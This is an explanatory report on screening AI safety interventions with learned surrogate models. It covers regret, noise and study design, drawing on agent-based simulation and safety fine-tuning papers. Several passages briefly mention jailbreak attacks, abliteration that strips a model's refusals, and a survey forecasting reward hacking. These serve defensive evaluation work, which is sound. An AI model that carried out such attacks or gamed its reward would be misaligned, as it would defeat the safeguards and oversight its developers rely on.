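# Screening AI safety interventions with a learned surrogate, and where its errors fall near the best candidates

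## Surrogates, expensive simulations and the screening problem

A surrogate is a statistical model fitted to past runs of a slow or resource-intensive procedure and used to predict the results of new runs quickly. Simulation researchers also call it an emulator or a metamodel. Engineers have fitted surrogates to slow computer codes since at least the 1980s, and social scientists later applied them to simulated populations. People who test ways of making AI systems safer have a similar problem, because testing an idea thoroughly takes far more work than coming up with one.

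Suppose a team has 300 possible safety interventions for a language model, each a different mix of extra training data, input filters and monitoring rules. Testing one properly requires retraining the model, attacking it at length and grading the responses, and the team can afford only twenty tests. It could choose twenty interventions by intuition, or it could screen all 300 by fitting a surrogate to its records of 150 earlier tests, scoring each intervention with it, and testing the twenty that score highest. Few researchers have tried this directly on safety interventions, so most of the evidence comes from social simulation and machine-learning benchmarks.

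A *candidate* is one intervention, or one setting of an intervention, that the team could choose. The *pool size* N is the number of candidates the surrogate scores before the team selects one; here N = 300. The *full evaluation* is the expensive procedure that the surrogate stands in for, such as a simulation run or a complete safety test of a trained model. A *configuration* is one complete setting of the inputs, and a *run* is a single execution at that configuration. Because chance affects the result, a team may run a configuration several times with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random draws.

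A candidate x has a true value v(x), the average outcome it would show over very many runs, and a surrogate score s(x). Higher values always mean safer. Some raw measurements point the other way: the attack success rate, for example, is the share of attacks that obtain a harmful response. In that case the value is one minus the rate. If x̂ is the candidate with the best score in the pool, two quantities describe what can go wrong:

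over-prediction = s(x̂) − v(x̂)

regret = max v(x) − v(x̂), with the maximum taken over the whole pool

Suppose the surrogate gives its selected candidate a score of 0.95, the candidate's true value is 0.82, and the best candidate in the pool has a true value of 0.90. The over-prediction is 0.13 and the regret is 0.08. Either error can occur without the other. A surrogate that adds 0.10 to every candidate's true value still picks the best one, so its regret is zero. A surrogate can also score its selected candidate correctly but have a large regret because it scored a better candidate too low.

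### Why a simulation run is slow and random

Most of the relevant experience with surrogates comes from agent-based models, which are simulations where many agents follow rules and interact, and the researcher measures the outcome across the whole population. For example, Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026), in *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, simulated foxes and bandicoots (small marsupials) on a grid of 60 by 60 patches for 1,000 time steps. Bandicoots move towards grass they can see, and foxes move towards bandicoots. An animal gains energy by eating, loses one unit per step, and has a 50% chance of reproducing once it is old enough and has enough energy. Hunters may kill either species in certain zones. Thirteen settings control the simulation, including the share of grassland open to hunting and the energy a bandicoot gets from a meal. Researchers have to run the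 model to find out whether both species survive under a given configuration.

A run is slow because the computer must work through every agent at every step. Furtado and Andreão (2022), in *Machine Learning Simulates Agent-Based Model Towards Policy*, report that one run of a Brazilian policy simulation takes about thirty minutes. At that speed, 1,000 configurations with twenty seeds each would take 10,000 hours on a single processor.

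Each configuration has to be run with several seeds because its outcome can vary from run to run. Saves and colleagues first ran 650 configurations with five seeds each. Both species died out in 60% of the runs, only the prey survived in 27%, and the two coexisted in 13%. A perfect predictor, one that knew the median outcome of every configuration, would have matched 95.3% of these runs. When the researchers narrowed the settings to the region where coexistence was plausible and ran 650 new configurations twenty times each, this ceiling fell to 89.6%. Part of the drop may come from the extra seeds, since the median of only five runs tends to agree with those runs. A neural network fitted to the second batch classified 80.1% of runs correctly, so roughly half of its errors came from noise that no surrogate could have removed.

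The same noise sets the price of a full evaluation. Saves and colleagues scored extinction as 0, prey survival as 0.5 and coexistence as 1, and estimated the runs needed per configuration as

n = (1.96 σ / ε)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs of one configuration and ε is the margin of error they would accept at 95% confidence. For a margin of 0.1 the average came to 20.58 runs, and they settled on twenty. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. Safety tests of trained models have this problem too, since results can vary with the training seed, the sampled responses and the attacks that the testers happened to try.

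### How a random forest predicts

Almost any method of fitting inputs to outputs can serve as a surrogate. Random forests are a common choice, and they are built from simpler models called regression trees. A regression tree splits past runs into groups based on their inputs. The final groups are called leaves, and the tree's prediction for a new case is the average outcome in the leaf where that case lands.

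Here are eight invented past tests of safety interventions. Each has two inputs, the number of refusal examples added to the training data and the strictness of an input filter on a scale from 0 to 1. The value is the share of attacks that failed.

| Run | Refusal examples (thousands) | Filter strictness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
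| D | 6 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| E | 7 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| F | 8 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| G | 9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| H | 10 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

To grow the tree, the algorithm tries every possible cut on every input and keeps the one that most reduces the variance of the outcomes within the resulting groups. The best first cut for these runs is at 4,500 refusal examples, midway between runs C and D. It lowers the variance from 0.030 to an average of 0.005 within the two groups. Runs A, B and C are below the cut, and if the algorithm doesn't split groups of fewer than four runs, they form a leaf with an average of 0.45. The other five runs split again at a filter strictness of 0.45. Runs D and G form a leaf with an average of 0.68, and runs E, F and H form one with an average of 0.84.

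A new candidate with 8,500 refusal examples and a strictness of 0.8 lies above both cuts, so the tree predicts 0.84. Every other candidate in that leaf gets the same prediction.

Trees fitted to real simulations look much the same. In the first batch of fox and bandicoot runs, the main split was at about 31% of the grassland covered by hunting zones. When the zones covered more than that and the bandicoot hunting quota was over 18%, the average outcome was only 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1.

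A single tree is unstable, because a few different runs in the data can move the cuts and change the predictions. The remedy that Breiman (2001) proposed in *Random Forests* was to grow many trees that differ from one another and average them. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, set out the steps. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random sample from the past runs, usually with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others drop out. At each split it considers only a random subset of the inputs. It stops splitting when the groups are small, and the forest's prediction is the plain average over all M trees:

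s(x) = (1/M) × [T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_M(x)]

If three trees predict 0.84, 0.79 and 0.86 for the new candidate, the forest's score is 0.83. A widely used software package grows 500 trees by default and tries a third of the inputs at each split.

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the trees make different mistakes. Breiman proved that, when the trees are right on average, the forest's mean squared error is at most the error of a typical tree multiplied by the correlation between the errors of different trees. The forest uses random samples and random subsets of inputs to keep that correlation low. On a standard set of Boston house prices, he estimated a single tree's error at 26.3 and the correlation at 0.45, which gives a bound of about 11.8, and the forest's error on test data was 10.2.

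### From Gaussian processes to machine learning

Simulation researchers were already fitting simple regression formulas to their models in the 1970s, and forests came into use fairly late. The usual reference for statistical emulation is *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (1989), in which Sacks, Welch and colleagues wanted a fast predictor for slow scientific codes. They modelled the code's output as a random process, which gave them a prediction at each untried input and an estimate of its uncertainty. The standard version uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal, usually with similar outputs at nearby inputs. Many of the codes were deterministic, so the same inputs always gave the same output, which is generally not true of agent-based models.

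In *Metamodels for Evaluating, Calibrating and Applying Agent-Based Models*, Pietzsch, Fiedler and colleagues (2020) found 40 applications of surrogates to agent-based models in 27 papers published between 2005 and 2019. They rated Gaussian processes highest for predicting a model's behaviour in new scenarios, with random forests somewhat behind. However, their ratings reflect how thoroughly each paper assessed its own surrogate, not how accurate the surrogates were on the same data.

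Machine-learning surrogates for agent-based models became more common from about 2018, when Lamperti and colleagues used random forests. One reason is that Gaussian processes, as usually applied, assume that outputs vary smoothly with inputs, while an agent-based model can tip from one regime into another after a small change. Angione, Silverman and Yaneske (2020), in *Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations*, had this problem with a model of social care in the United Kingdom. Their first Gaussian process, fitted to 400 runs with specialised software, could not reproduce the model's output. They then compared nine methods with little tuning. With 800 runs, a neural network had a mean squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for a second Gaussian process and 2.97 for a random forest. With 200 runs, the forest did worse than linear regression.

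That result covers one model and one output, and the authors do not claim that the ranking carries over to others. It is still a reason not to choose a forest by habit, particularly for a team with only 150 past tests. *Leveraging deep generative modelling at the agent level in discrete-event simulations* (2026) deals with simulations so slow that researchers cannot complete enough full runs to fit an emulator.

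### Four uses of a surrogate

How accurate a surrogate must be depends on its use. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how much each input matters. Saves and colleagues used their neural network for this and found that the energy a bandicoot gains from eating on its own accounted for 7.6% of the variation in the predicted chance of coexistence, and for 45.9% when they included its interactions with other settings. A linear analysis of the same batch of runs had put its contribution at 0.09%. Sensitivity figures like these average over the whole range of inputs, so a surrogate can be wrong in many places and still give a useful answer.

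*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) defines *calibration* as estimating a simulator's unknown parameters from observed data. An ecologist might adjust the bandicoots' energy gain until the simulated populations resemble field counts. In calibration, the surrogate has to be accurate near the settings that fit, but the ecologist can run the full model at the estimated settings and compare its output with the observations.

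In *prediction*, the surrogate replaces the simulation for new scenarios. Its average error over typical cases is a reasonable guide if the new scenarios resemble the old ones. Policy changes can break that condition, so a team screening interventions also needs to consider whether the surrogate responds to an intervention as the original model would. According to *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), modellers mostly use surrogates to speed up statistical inference and do not generally consider this question.

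*Optimisation* means searching for the configuration with the best outcome, and it includes screening. Pietzsch and colleagues count optimisation as a kind of calibration, whereas *A Methodology for Fitting and Validating Metamodels in Simulation* lists it as a separate goal. The separate label is more useful here because optimisation uses only the top of the surrogate's ranking. Suppose that in the pool of 300 the surrogate is off by 0.02 on 290 candidates and by 0.15 on the ten it ranks highest. The average error is only about 0.024, but the team is choosing among the ten, where every score is off by 0.15. This pattern is plausible because selecting the top-ranked candidates favours those whose scores happen to be too high.

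Overall fit is not enough to judge a surrogate for simulation optimisation. *Performance measures for selection of metamodels to be used in simulation optimization* (2002) proposed six measures for choosing between surrogates, covering both how closely a surrogate fits the response and whether it puts the optimum in the right place.

In practice, people can check the surrogate's winner before relying on it. *A new Taxonomy of Global Optimization Algorithms* (Stork, Eiben and Bartz-Beielstein, 2018) describes three layers: the real process, a simulation of it, and a surrogate fitted to either one. Each layer takes fewer resources to evaluate than the one before, but is less faithful. People search on the surrogate and use the other layers to verify promising candidates. The safety team does this verification with its twenty full evaluations. It can run all twenty at the end, or run some earlier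 and use the results to refit the surrogate before choosing the rest. The tutorial *Simulation optimization using metamodels* describes the second option for simulations in general.

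## Defining the candidate interventions, the outcome and the full evaluation

A surrogate can learn from the team's 150 past tests only if each test is a row of numbers, with inputs that describe the intervention and a value for how safe the result was. The team therefore has to decide how to describe an intervention, which results count towards its value, and what a full evaluation consists of. Changing any of these later can make the old rows useless, so the team should settle them before fitting the surrogate.

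### Describing an intervention as inputs

The simplest inputs are components that are either on or off. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched for good guardrails around Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model whose weights stayed fixed. Four short safety instructions could each be present or absent in the system prompt, the standing text before a user's message. Two were instructions to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get round safety rules, and two were instructions to refuse to write malware. A separate classifier estimated the probability that an exchange was harmful, and a filter could replace the response with a refusal if that probability was too high. The filter had three modes, so there were 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations.

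The "strict" filter mode blocks less than the "mild" one, because strict replaces only responses with a probability of 0.8 or more, while mild replaces any at 0.5 or more. If someone coded none, mild and strict as 0, 1 and 2, the surrogate would get an order that doesn't match their effect. Malware attacks succeeded on average 50% of the time with no filter, 47% with strict and 44% with mild. It is better to enter the threshold itself, with a number just above 1 for no filter. The surrogate can then score thresholds that nobody has tested, such as 0.65. Some choices have no natural number, but some of their options are more alike than others. For these, *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator Can Solve Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization More Efficiently* (Abe, Wang and Watanabe, 2025) shows how to give a search method a distance between categories.

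Other inputs are amounts, and a larger amount is not always safer. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes mixing safety examples into the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. A mixing ratio of 0.1 worked well, but in most cases the results got worse again as the ratio approached 0.3. In one test of Llama 3, the harmful score rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. If all of the team's past runs used ratios below 0.1, the surrogate could not learn about this reversal from the data. Steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction, has a similar problem with two inputs, the layer and the strength of the push. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), steering works across a wide range of settings for some concepts but only in a narrow range for others, which widely spaced past runs could miss.

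The shares in a data mixture add up to one, so raising one share lowers others. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which covers safety training for a small Brazilian Portuguese model, researchers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 and kept the number of general examples fixed. The general share of the data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and the model refused nearly twice as many harmless requests. A surrogate whose only input was the number of general examples would make the same prediction for both mixtures. The researchers then varied the general share alone, from 10% to 60%, in six training runs.

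Some inputs exist only when another input has a certain value. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a training recipe by its training method, the fraction of attacks it takes from each source, its mixture of new safety data, old safety data and general tasks, and settings such as the learning rate. Each method has its own settings, so a table of past recipes has blanks, and a zero in a blank cell may mean something other than "does not apply". Zero can also mislead in cells that do apply. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang et al., 2026) has an input for the number of model layers that training targets. The values 1, 2 and 3 mean that many layers, but 0 means all of them. A surrogate that treats this input as an ordinary number puts "all layers" next to "one layer".

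### Which outcomes count

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a surrogate fitted to attack success alone will favour interventions that make the model useless. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a milder example. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on hard harmful prompts cut attack success to 2.1%, but the model then refused most harmless prompts that were phrased like jailbreaks. Adding harmless prompts of that kind to the training data raised attack success to 5.1% but reduced refusals of them from 74–84% to 30–51%, where each range covers two ways of choosing the training prompts. The second model ranks lower on attack success, although most people would prefer it.

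The team therefore needs at least three outcomes: attack success, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and loss of capability. It also needs a rule for combining them. Abdulkadir used a weighted sum, with 0.4 on malware attacks, 0.4 on jailbreaks, 0.1 on a measure of behaviour on benign prompts and 0.1 on response time. Brugere and colleagues used a product:

value = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of capability kept

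Harm is a classifier's score for the model's compliance with harmful requests. Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that answer the question. Capability is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, divided by the undefended model's accuracy and capped at 1.

The choice of rule matters. Brugere and colleagues tested defences against abliteration, an attack that edits an open model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. Here are three of their results for Llama-3.2-1B, with a weighted sum that gives safety a weight of 0.8 and the other two terms 0.1 each. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is an earlier defence, and INSEP is their own.

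| Model | Harm | Worst behaviour score | Capability kept | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.600 | 0.940 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| LAT | 0.003 | 0.132 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| INSEP | 0.088 | 0.913 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

LAT makes this model refuse about 87% of harmless prompts. The weighted sum still ranks it far above the undefended model and just below INSEP, but the product ranks it last.

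Zheng and colleagues instead pick the recipe with the largest safety gain among those that lose at most three percentage points on the share of harmless requests answered and on instruction following. A limit like this is easy to explain, but it excludes a recipe that loses 3.1 points however safe it is, so a surrogate has to be accurate close to the limit. Whichever rule the team picks, the team should store each outcome in its own column so that it can change the weights or limits later without repeating any tests.

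### What one full evaluation costs

For Abdulkadir's guardrails, a full evaluation meant running 150 prompts at about eight seconds each, or roughly twenty minutes on one processor, with no training. Interventions that change the model take far more work to evaluate. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence with three random seeds and repeated most attacks with three separate seeds, which gave 33 measurements of harm for each combination of defence and base model.

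Some interventions need more seeds than others. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's average value was 0.864 with a standard error of 0.016. A defence called AMRA averaged 0.416 with a standard error of 0.197, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 between training runs. By the formula Saves and colleagues used for foxes and bandicoots, a margin of error of 0.1 would require about 45 training runs for AMRA and one for INSEP. These figures are rough because three seeds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, but a team that trains every candidate only once will get very unreliable results for some of them.

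The final tests in *ReSI* cover 4,598 items across eight benchmarks. They include 159 harmful goals that an automated attacker pursues through up to ten plans of seven conversational turns each. Running these tests on every recipe was impractical, so Zheng and colleagues chose between recipes using a few hundred items.

### Surrogates, pilots and proxy models

Teams use several substitutes for a full evaluation that take less compute, and their names overlap. Researchers who train small models to predict the results of large ones sometimes call the small models surrogates, but a team using a learned surrogate scores new candidates without running any language model.

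| Stand-in | What the team runs for each new candidate | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Learned surrogate | Only the fitted formula | Results from many similar candidates |
| Low-budget pilot | The real intervention on the real model, with less training or fewer test prompts | Nothing |
| Small proxy model | The intervention on a smaller model | Reason to think that rankings carry over to the large model |

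A surrogate can score 300 candidates in a second, but it has no information about types of intervention that are missing from its data. A pilot can test a completely new type, but the team has to run a separate pilot for each candidate. A team can also combine the two by fitting a surrogate to pilot results, though the surrogate will then reproduce any errors in the pilots.

### A model-guided search over guardrails

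Abdulkadir first tested all 48 configurations on 50 prompts from each of three datasets: malware requests, jailbreaks and benign requests. Abdulkadir then searched the same 48 with Optuna, an open-source package that proposes settings to try. The search ran 24 trials on only 10 prompts per dataset, and Abdulkadir re-tested the best five configurations on all 50 prompts per dataset.

Optuna's default search model is the tree-structured Parzen estimator. *Parameter-Efficient Deep Learning for Ultrasound-Based Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) explains that the estimator starts with randomly chosen configurations, then splits the results into good and bad groups and estimates how the inputs are distributed in each. It proposes settings that are common in the good group and rare in the bad one. Suppose that after 20 trials, four of the five configurations in the good group use the mild filter,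 as do four of the fifteen in the bad group. The mild filter's shares are then 80% and 27%, a ratio of 3. If the strict filter's shares are 20% and 33%, its ratio is 0.6, so the next trial will probably use the mild filter. The method smooths these shares so that it never rules out an option. By default, Optuna does this for each input separately, so it can miss instructions that only work together.

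This limited kind of surrogate uses past runs to rank untested candidates but doesn't predict their values, so there is no over-prediction to measure.

The full grid took 48 × 150 = 7,200 prompts. The fast search took 24 × 30 = 720, and the re-test added 5 × 150 = 750, for a total of 1,470. Abdulkadir reports about ten times fewer evaluations and eight times less time. The tenfold figure fits the fast search alone, and including the re-test lowers it to 4.9 times fewer prompts.

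The search found configurations about as good as the best in the grid. That would not be hard even without a model, because 24 different configurations picked at random from the 48 would include at least one of the best five 97.5% of the time. The study did not compare its search with random search. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for a different problem, choosing how to blend the weights of several models. Its model-guided search beat random search in 11 of 12 settings, but the gain was small when there was only one number to choose. With 48 options, it is harder to tell which of the tested configurations is best than to include a good one among them.

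### How much noise there is in ten prompts

If a configuration's true attack success rate is p and the team tests it on n randomly drawn prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate near 0.4, the standard error is about 0.15 with 10 prompts and 0.07 with 50. The sixteen configurations with the mild filter had malware success rates between 0.38 and 0.48 in the full grid. Even with 50 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is 0.10 if each configuration has its own prompts, which is about as large as the gap between the best and the worst of the sixteen.

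The combined score has the same problem. With response time excluded, the scores of the best five configurations in the paper's table range from 0.540 to 0.544, where lower is better. The standard error is about 0.03 with 50 prompts per dataset and 0.07 with 10, so the scores were too noisy to distinguish these configurations. Picking the best of many noisy scores also tends to favor configurations that scored well by chance.

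These calculations treat the configurations' errors as independent, but every configuration faced the same prompts, and a prompt that is easy to refuse is easy for nearly all of them. One sign of this in the table is that the malware rates have a standard deviation of 0.048 across configurations, less than the 0.07 that independent errors alone would produce. Shared prompts make comparisons more precise. Suppose two configurations give different results on only 10 of the 50 prompts. The standard error of the difference between their rates is then about √10 / 50 = 0.06 instead of 0.10. To get this added precision, the team has to keep the result for each prompt as well as the overall rate. Sharing prompts doesn't help if the 50 prompts are unlike the attacks the model will face later, because every configuration's rate will then be off in much the same way.

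A surrogate can also detect effects that comparing any two rows would not reveal. The mild filter had a lower malware success rate than no filter for 13 of the 16 combinations of instructions, and the same rate for the other three. Few of those gaps would mean much alone, but together they are fairly convincing. The data can therefore support a surrogate's prediction that the mild filter is better than no filter, but hardly its prediction of which instructions work best with that filter.

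### When one classifier filters and judges

Abdulkadir acknowledges another weakness in the study, which more prompts would not fix. The classifier that filters the responses also decides whether an attack succeeded. If it assigns a harmful response a low probability of being harmful, the filter lets the response through and the evaluation counts it as safe. A surrogate fitted to these results will learn to rate configurations higher when the classifier misses their failures.

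With the mild filter, 88–90% of jailbreaks still counted as successful, even though the filter had already replaced every response whose probability of harm was 0.5 or more. If the evaluation used the same cut-off, the remaining "successes" must be refusals that the classifier flagged as harmful, perhaps because it reads the prompt as well as the response. This is a guess, since the paper gives no separate cut-off for judging, but reading twenty of the flagged exchanges would show whether it is right.

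The measure for benign prompts is also doubtful. Abdulkadir uses the share of benign prompts whose final response the classifier labels harmful as a proxy for over-refusal. A refusal would rarely look harmful, so a system that refused every benign prompt could get a nearly perfect score. With no safety instructions, the rate fell from 0.42 to 0.22 when the mild filter was on, but some of that improvement may come from the filter turning harmless answers into refusals. A team can avoid both problems by using a different judge from the filter, checking a sample by hand, and counting refusals directly.

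### Pilots of the real intervention

*ReSI* is an automated system that improves a model's safety in rounds. In each round, three attack methods look for prompts that make the current model respond harmfully. The system then chooses which attacks to train on and how. One training method teaches the model to critique unsafe answers, another uses pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, and the third uses reinforcement learning with a reward for safe and helpful responses.

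Combining each attack source with each method gives up to nine recipes. Each recipe gets a pilot with 512 successful attacks from its source. In the pilots, the first two methods run for 128 training updates instead of the 512 in a full run, and reinforcement learning runs for 8 iterations instead of 62. All nine pilots together take about as much training as two full runs.

The system ranks the pilots by safety gain, which is the fall in attack success on 128 held-out requests. If the model already fails on fewer than 5% of those requests, the system uses 50 harder attacks instead. A recipe may need more data to work than its first pilot provides, so the system may give one recipe per round a second trial with up to 2,048 attacks. It considers recipes that did no harm in their first pilot, starting with the smallest gains. The best two recipes go to full training, where they must stay within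 the limits on harmless requests and instruction following. Recipes that fail can get up to three revisions, such as more general training data or a lower learning rate.

Zheng and colleagues applied this to four models. The average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns and was not used in training, fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The results on the harder single-turn attacks, harmless requests and instruction following are weaker evidence, because the tests used to choose recipes overlap with the final tests in those areas. The same GPT-4o judge also verified the attacks, ranked the recipes and scored the final safety tests, so its mistakes could affect all three steps.

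The limits covered only the tests used in selection, so performance could still fall on others. Ministral, one of the four models, dropped from 71.21% to 66.16% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning that was not part of the selection. The limits were also tight for such small tests. With 50 harmless requests, each is worth two percentage points, so a recipe could lose one request and still pass, but not two.

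One recipe for Qwen3.6-27B looked safer in its pilot than in the full run, with 16% attack success on the harder attacks in the pilot and 26% after full training. The data mixture had also changed, so the larger scale may not be the cause. On 50 prompts, those rates are 8 and 13 successes, so the difference could easily be noise. Instruction following was already down to 90% in the pilot, from 98% for the original model, but pilots are ranked only on safety. The full run failed on instruction following, at 92%, and the system had to repair the model with reinforcement learning.

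### Small proxy models

Companies that train large language models often compare training datasets on small models first. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 23 data recipes, which differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They trained small models of 70 to 125 million parameters on each recipe and compared the recipe rankings with those from larger models of up to a billion parameters. They tuned each large model's training settings to its recipe because developers do the same with their own data. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

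At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between dataset rankings from small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, and a slight change in it could reverse the order of two datasets. When the researchers lowered the rate enough, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models. They recommend a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

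They explain this with a single training step. The change in the model's loss on test data is roughly

−ηa + ½η²c

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Take invented values of a = 1.0 and c = 12 for dataset A, and a = 0.8 and c = 4 for dataset B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0094 and B by 0.0078, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by only 0.04 and B by 0.06. A low learning rate leaves mostly the first term, and in the experiments the ranking by that term was close to the ranking after full tuning.

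The experiments measured loss and capability benchmarks, not safety, and they concern training from scratch. Brugere and colleagues tested the same defences on models of different sizes, so their results allow a rough check for safety. The rank correlation across the seven defences is 0.75 between OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-13B, which belong to one family, and zero between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-14B, which come from different families. The defence representation rerouting came second on the small Llama model and last on the large Qwen model. INSEP came first on all four models, so testing on either small model would have identified the best defence. Seven defences are too few for a firm conclusion, but a small model from another family seems to predict the rest of the ranking poorly.

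### Surrogates fitted directly to safety results

No published study appears to have fitted a surrogate to full evaluations of many safety interventions and then checked its predictions on interventions left out of the fitting. In the closest work, Brugere and colleagues used Optuna to propose about 100 trained variants of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. They ranked the variants by a score that took less compute because it left out three of the five attacks, then reported the full score for the top three variants of each defence.

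For INSEP, the variant with the best screening score had a full value of 0.811, while the third-ranked had 0.949. If the researchers had kept only the top variant, their regret would have been at least 0.138. Representation rerouting had a similar reversal, with 0.476 for the first and 0.763 for the third. For the other three defences, neither of the lower-ranked variants beat the first. One of the attacks missing from the screening score was much more harmful against the top INSEP variant, at 0.308 compared with 0.030 for the third. Optuna's model did not cause the error, because the ranking used measured scores, and a perfect surrogate for the screening score would have produced the same ranking.

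Other studies predict safety results from different information. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) estimates, before fine-tuning, how often a model will respond unsafely afterward. For one dataset it predicted 52.10%, and the rate rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. For another it predicted 47.25%, and the result was 41.85%. Both predictions were too high by more than the whole change, but they ranked the two datasets correctly, which is what matters for screening. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a fitted model that forecasts reward hacking, where an AI system exploits flaws in its training reward. The model scores 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. The model uses diagnostics from the training process, so a team would have to start training each candidate to use it.

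Surrogates are more established for capabilities than for safety. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, use them to choose how to blend models for mathematics, coding and following instructions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its other scores and estimates the likely error of each prediction. It makes these predictions for whole models rather than interventions, but a team could use similar error estimates to flag the candidates whose predicted scores it should trust least.

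## Building the surrogate, with a worked case from policy simulation

Agent-based modellers have a fairly settled procedure for building surrogates. They set a range for each input, choose which configurations to run and how many times, pick an outcome to predict, and fit a model to the results. They often then add runs where the first fit is weak. A safety team can follow the same steps, but it will usually start from tests it ran for other reasons. Furtado and Andreão also started this way in their study of Brazilian housing policy, and they published enough detail to check how closely their surrogate agreed with the simulator.

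### Setting the input ranges

A surrogate is reliable, at best, inside the region covered by the simulation runs it learned from, so the ranges chosen for the settings determine which candidates it can score. Angione and colleagues varied the ten of their social care model's 22 adjustable settings that might matter for policy. They set the limits by experiment, because beyond certain values the simulated population usually collapsed or exploded.

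Widening the range of each of ten inputs by 20% makes the input space about six times larger (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), so the same runs cover it much more thinly. Robertson, Safta and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by dropping inputs in *Bayesian Calibration of Stochastic Agent Based Model via Random Forest*. Their simulator, CityCOVID, follows 2.7 million agents through the 2020 epidemic in Chicago. Earlier work had reduced its inputs to nine. The researchers fitted a random forest to the earlier runs, measured how much each input affected its predictions, and kept four. They also used those runs to set narrow ranges. The probability of staying at home, for example, varied only from 0.939 to 0.981, so the surrogate can't be relied on for a city where half the people stay at home.

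A safety team that wants to score candidates beyond the range of its past tests should run a few tests there first or leave those candidates out.

### Choosing which runs to make

Even a grid with only three values for each of ten inputs needs 59,049 configurations. Random configurations are easy to generate, but they leave some areas empty and crowd others. Several other designs spread the runs more evenly.

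*Latin hypercube sampling* divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are runs, and puts exactly one run in each slice. With four runs, refusal examples from 0 to 12,000 and filter strictness from 0 to 1, the slices are 3,000 examples and 0.25 of strictness wide. One valid design is:

| Run | Refusal examples | Filter strictness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 0.125 |
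| 3 | 7,500 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 10,500 | 0.375 |

Each input takes four different values, whereas a two-by-two grid would give it only two. But the rule does not guarantee good coverage of combinations. A design in which strictness always rose with the number of examples would also satisfy it, and nobody could tell the two effects apart. A common remedy is to generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose closest two runs are furthest apart.

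A *Sobol sequence* is a fixed list of points in which each new point falls into a gap left by earlier ones. For a single input, it begins 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875. A team can stop early or continue later and still have good coverage, whereas with a Latin hypercube the team must choose the number of runs in advance. Angione and colleagues used Sobol sampling under its other name, LP-tau, and Robertson and colleagues used a similar method, Halton sampling. The advantage over random sampling may shrink or disappear with many inputs.

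Inputs that are simply on or off have no values in between, so even spacing means little for them. A *covering array* is a list of runs in which every combination of values for any two inputs appears at least once. Software testers use such arrays to find faults that only occur when two settings coincide. For Abdulkadir's 48 guardrail configurations, six runs are enough to cover every pair:

| Run | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 3 | Instruction 4 | Filter |
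|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | none |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | none |
| 3 | off | off | on | on | mild |
| 4 | on | on | off | off | mild |
| 5 | off | on | off | on | strict |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | strict |

Six runs are too few to fit a useful surrogate, and they can miss an effect that appears only when three settings are combined, but they are a reasonable start if the team plans to add more. A team with 150 past results can also check them by counting how often each pair of settings occurred. If two components never appeared together, the surrogate's score for that combination is a guess.

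### How many repeats for each configuration

With a fixed number of runs, every repeat of one configuration means one fewer new configuration. Robertson and colleagues favored repeats, running 700 configurations with 50 random seeds each and fitting their forest to the averages. Averaging over 50 seeds reduces the standard error to about a seventh of the standard deviation between single runs.

Robertson and colleagues ran the simulator 35,000 times to build the forest. An earlier calibration of CityCOVID without a surrogate had taken just over 32,000 runs and 420,000 processor-hours. Robertson and colleagues describe their method as needing much less computation, and the forest did let them take 50,000 sampling steps without running the simulator, but building it took about as many runs as the earlier calibration.

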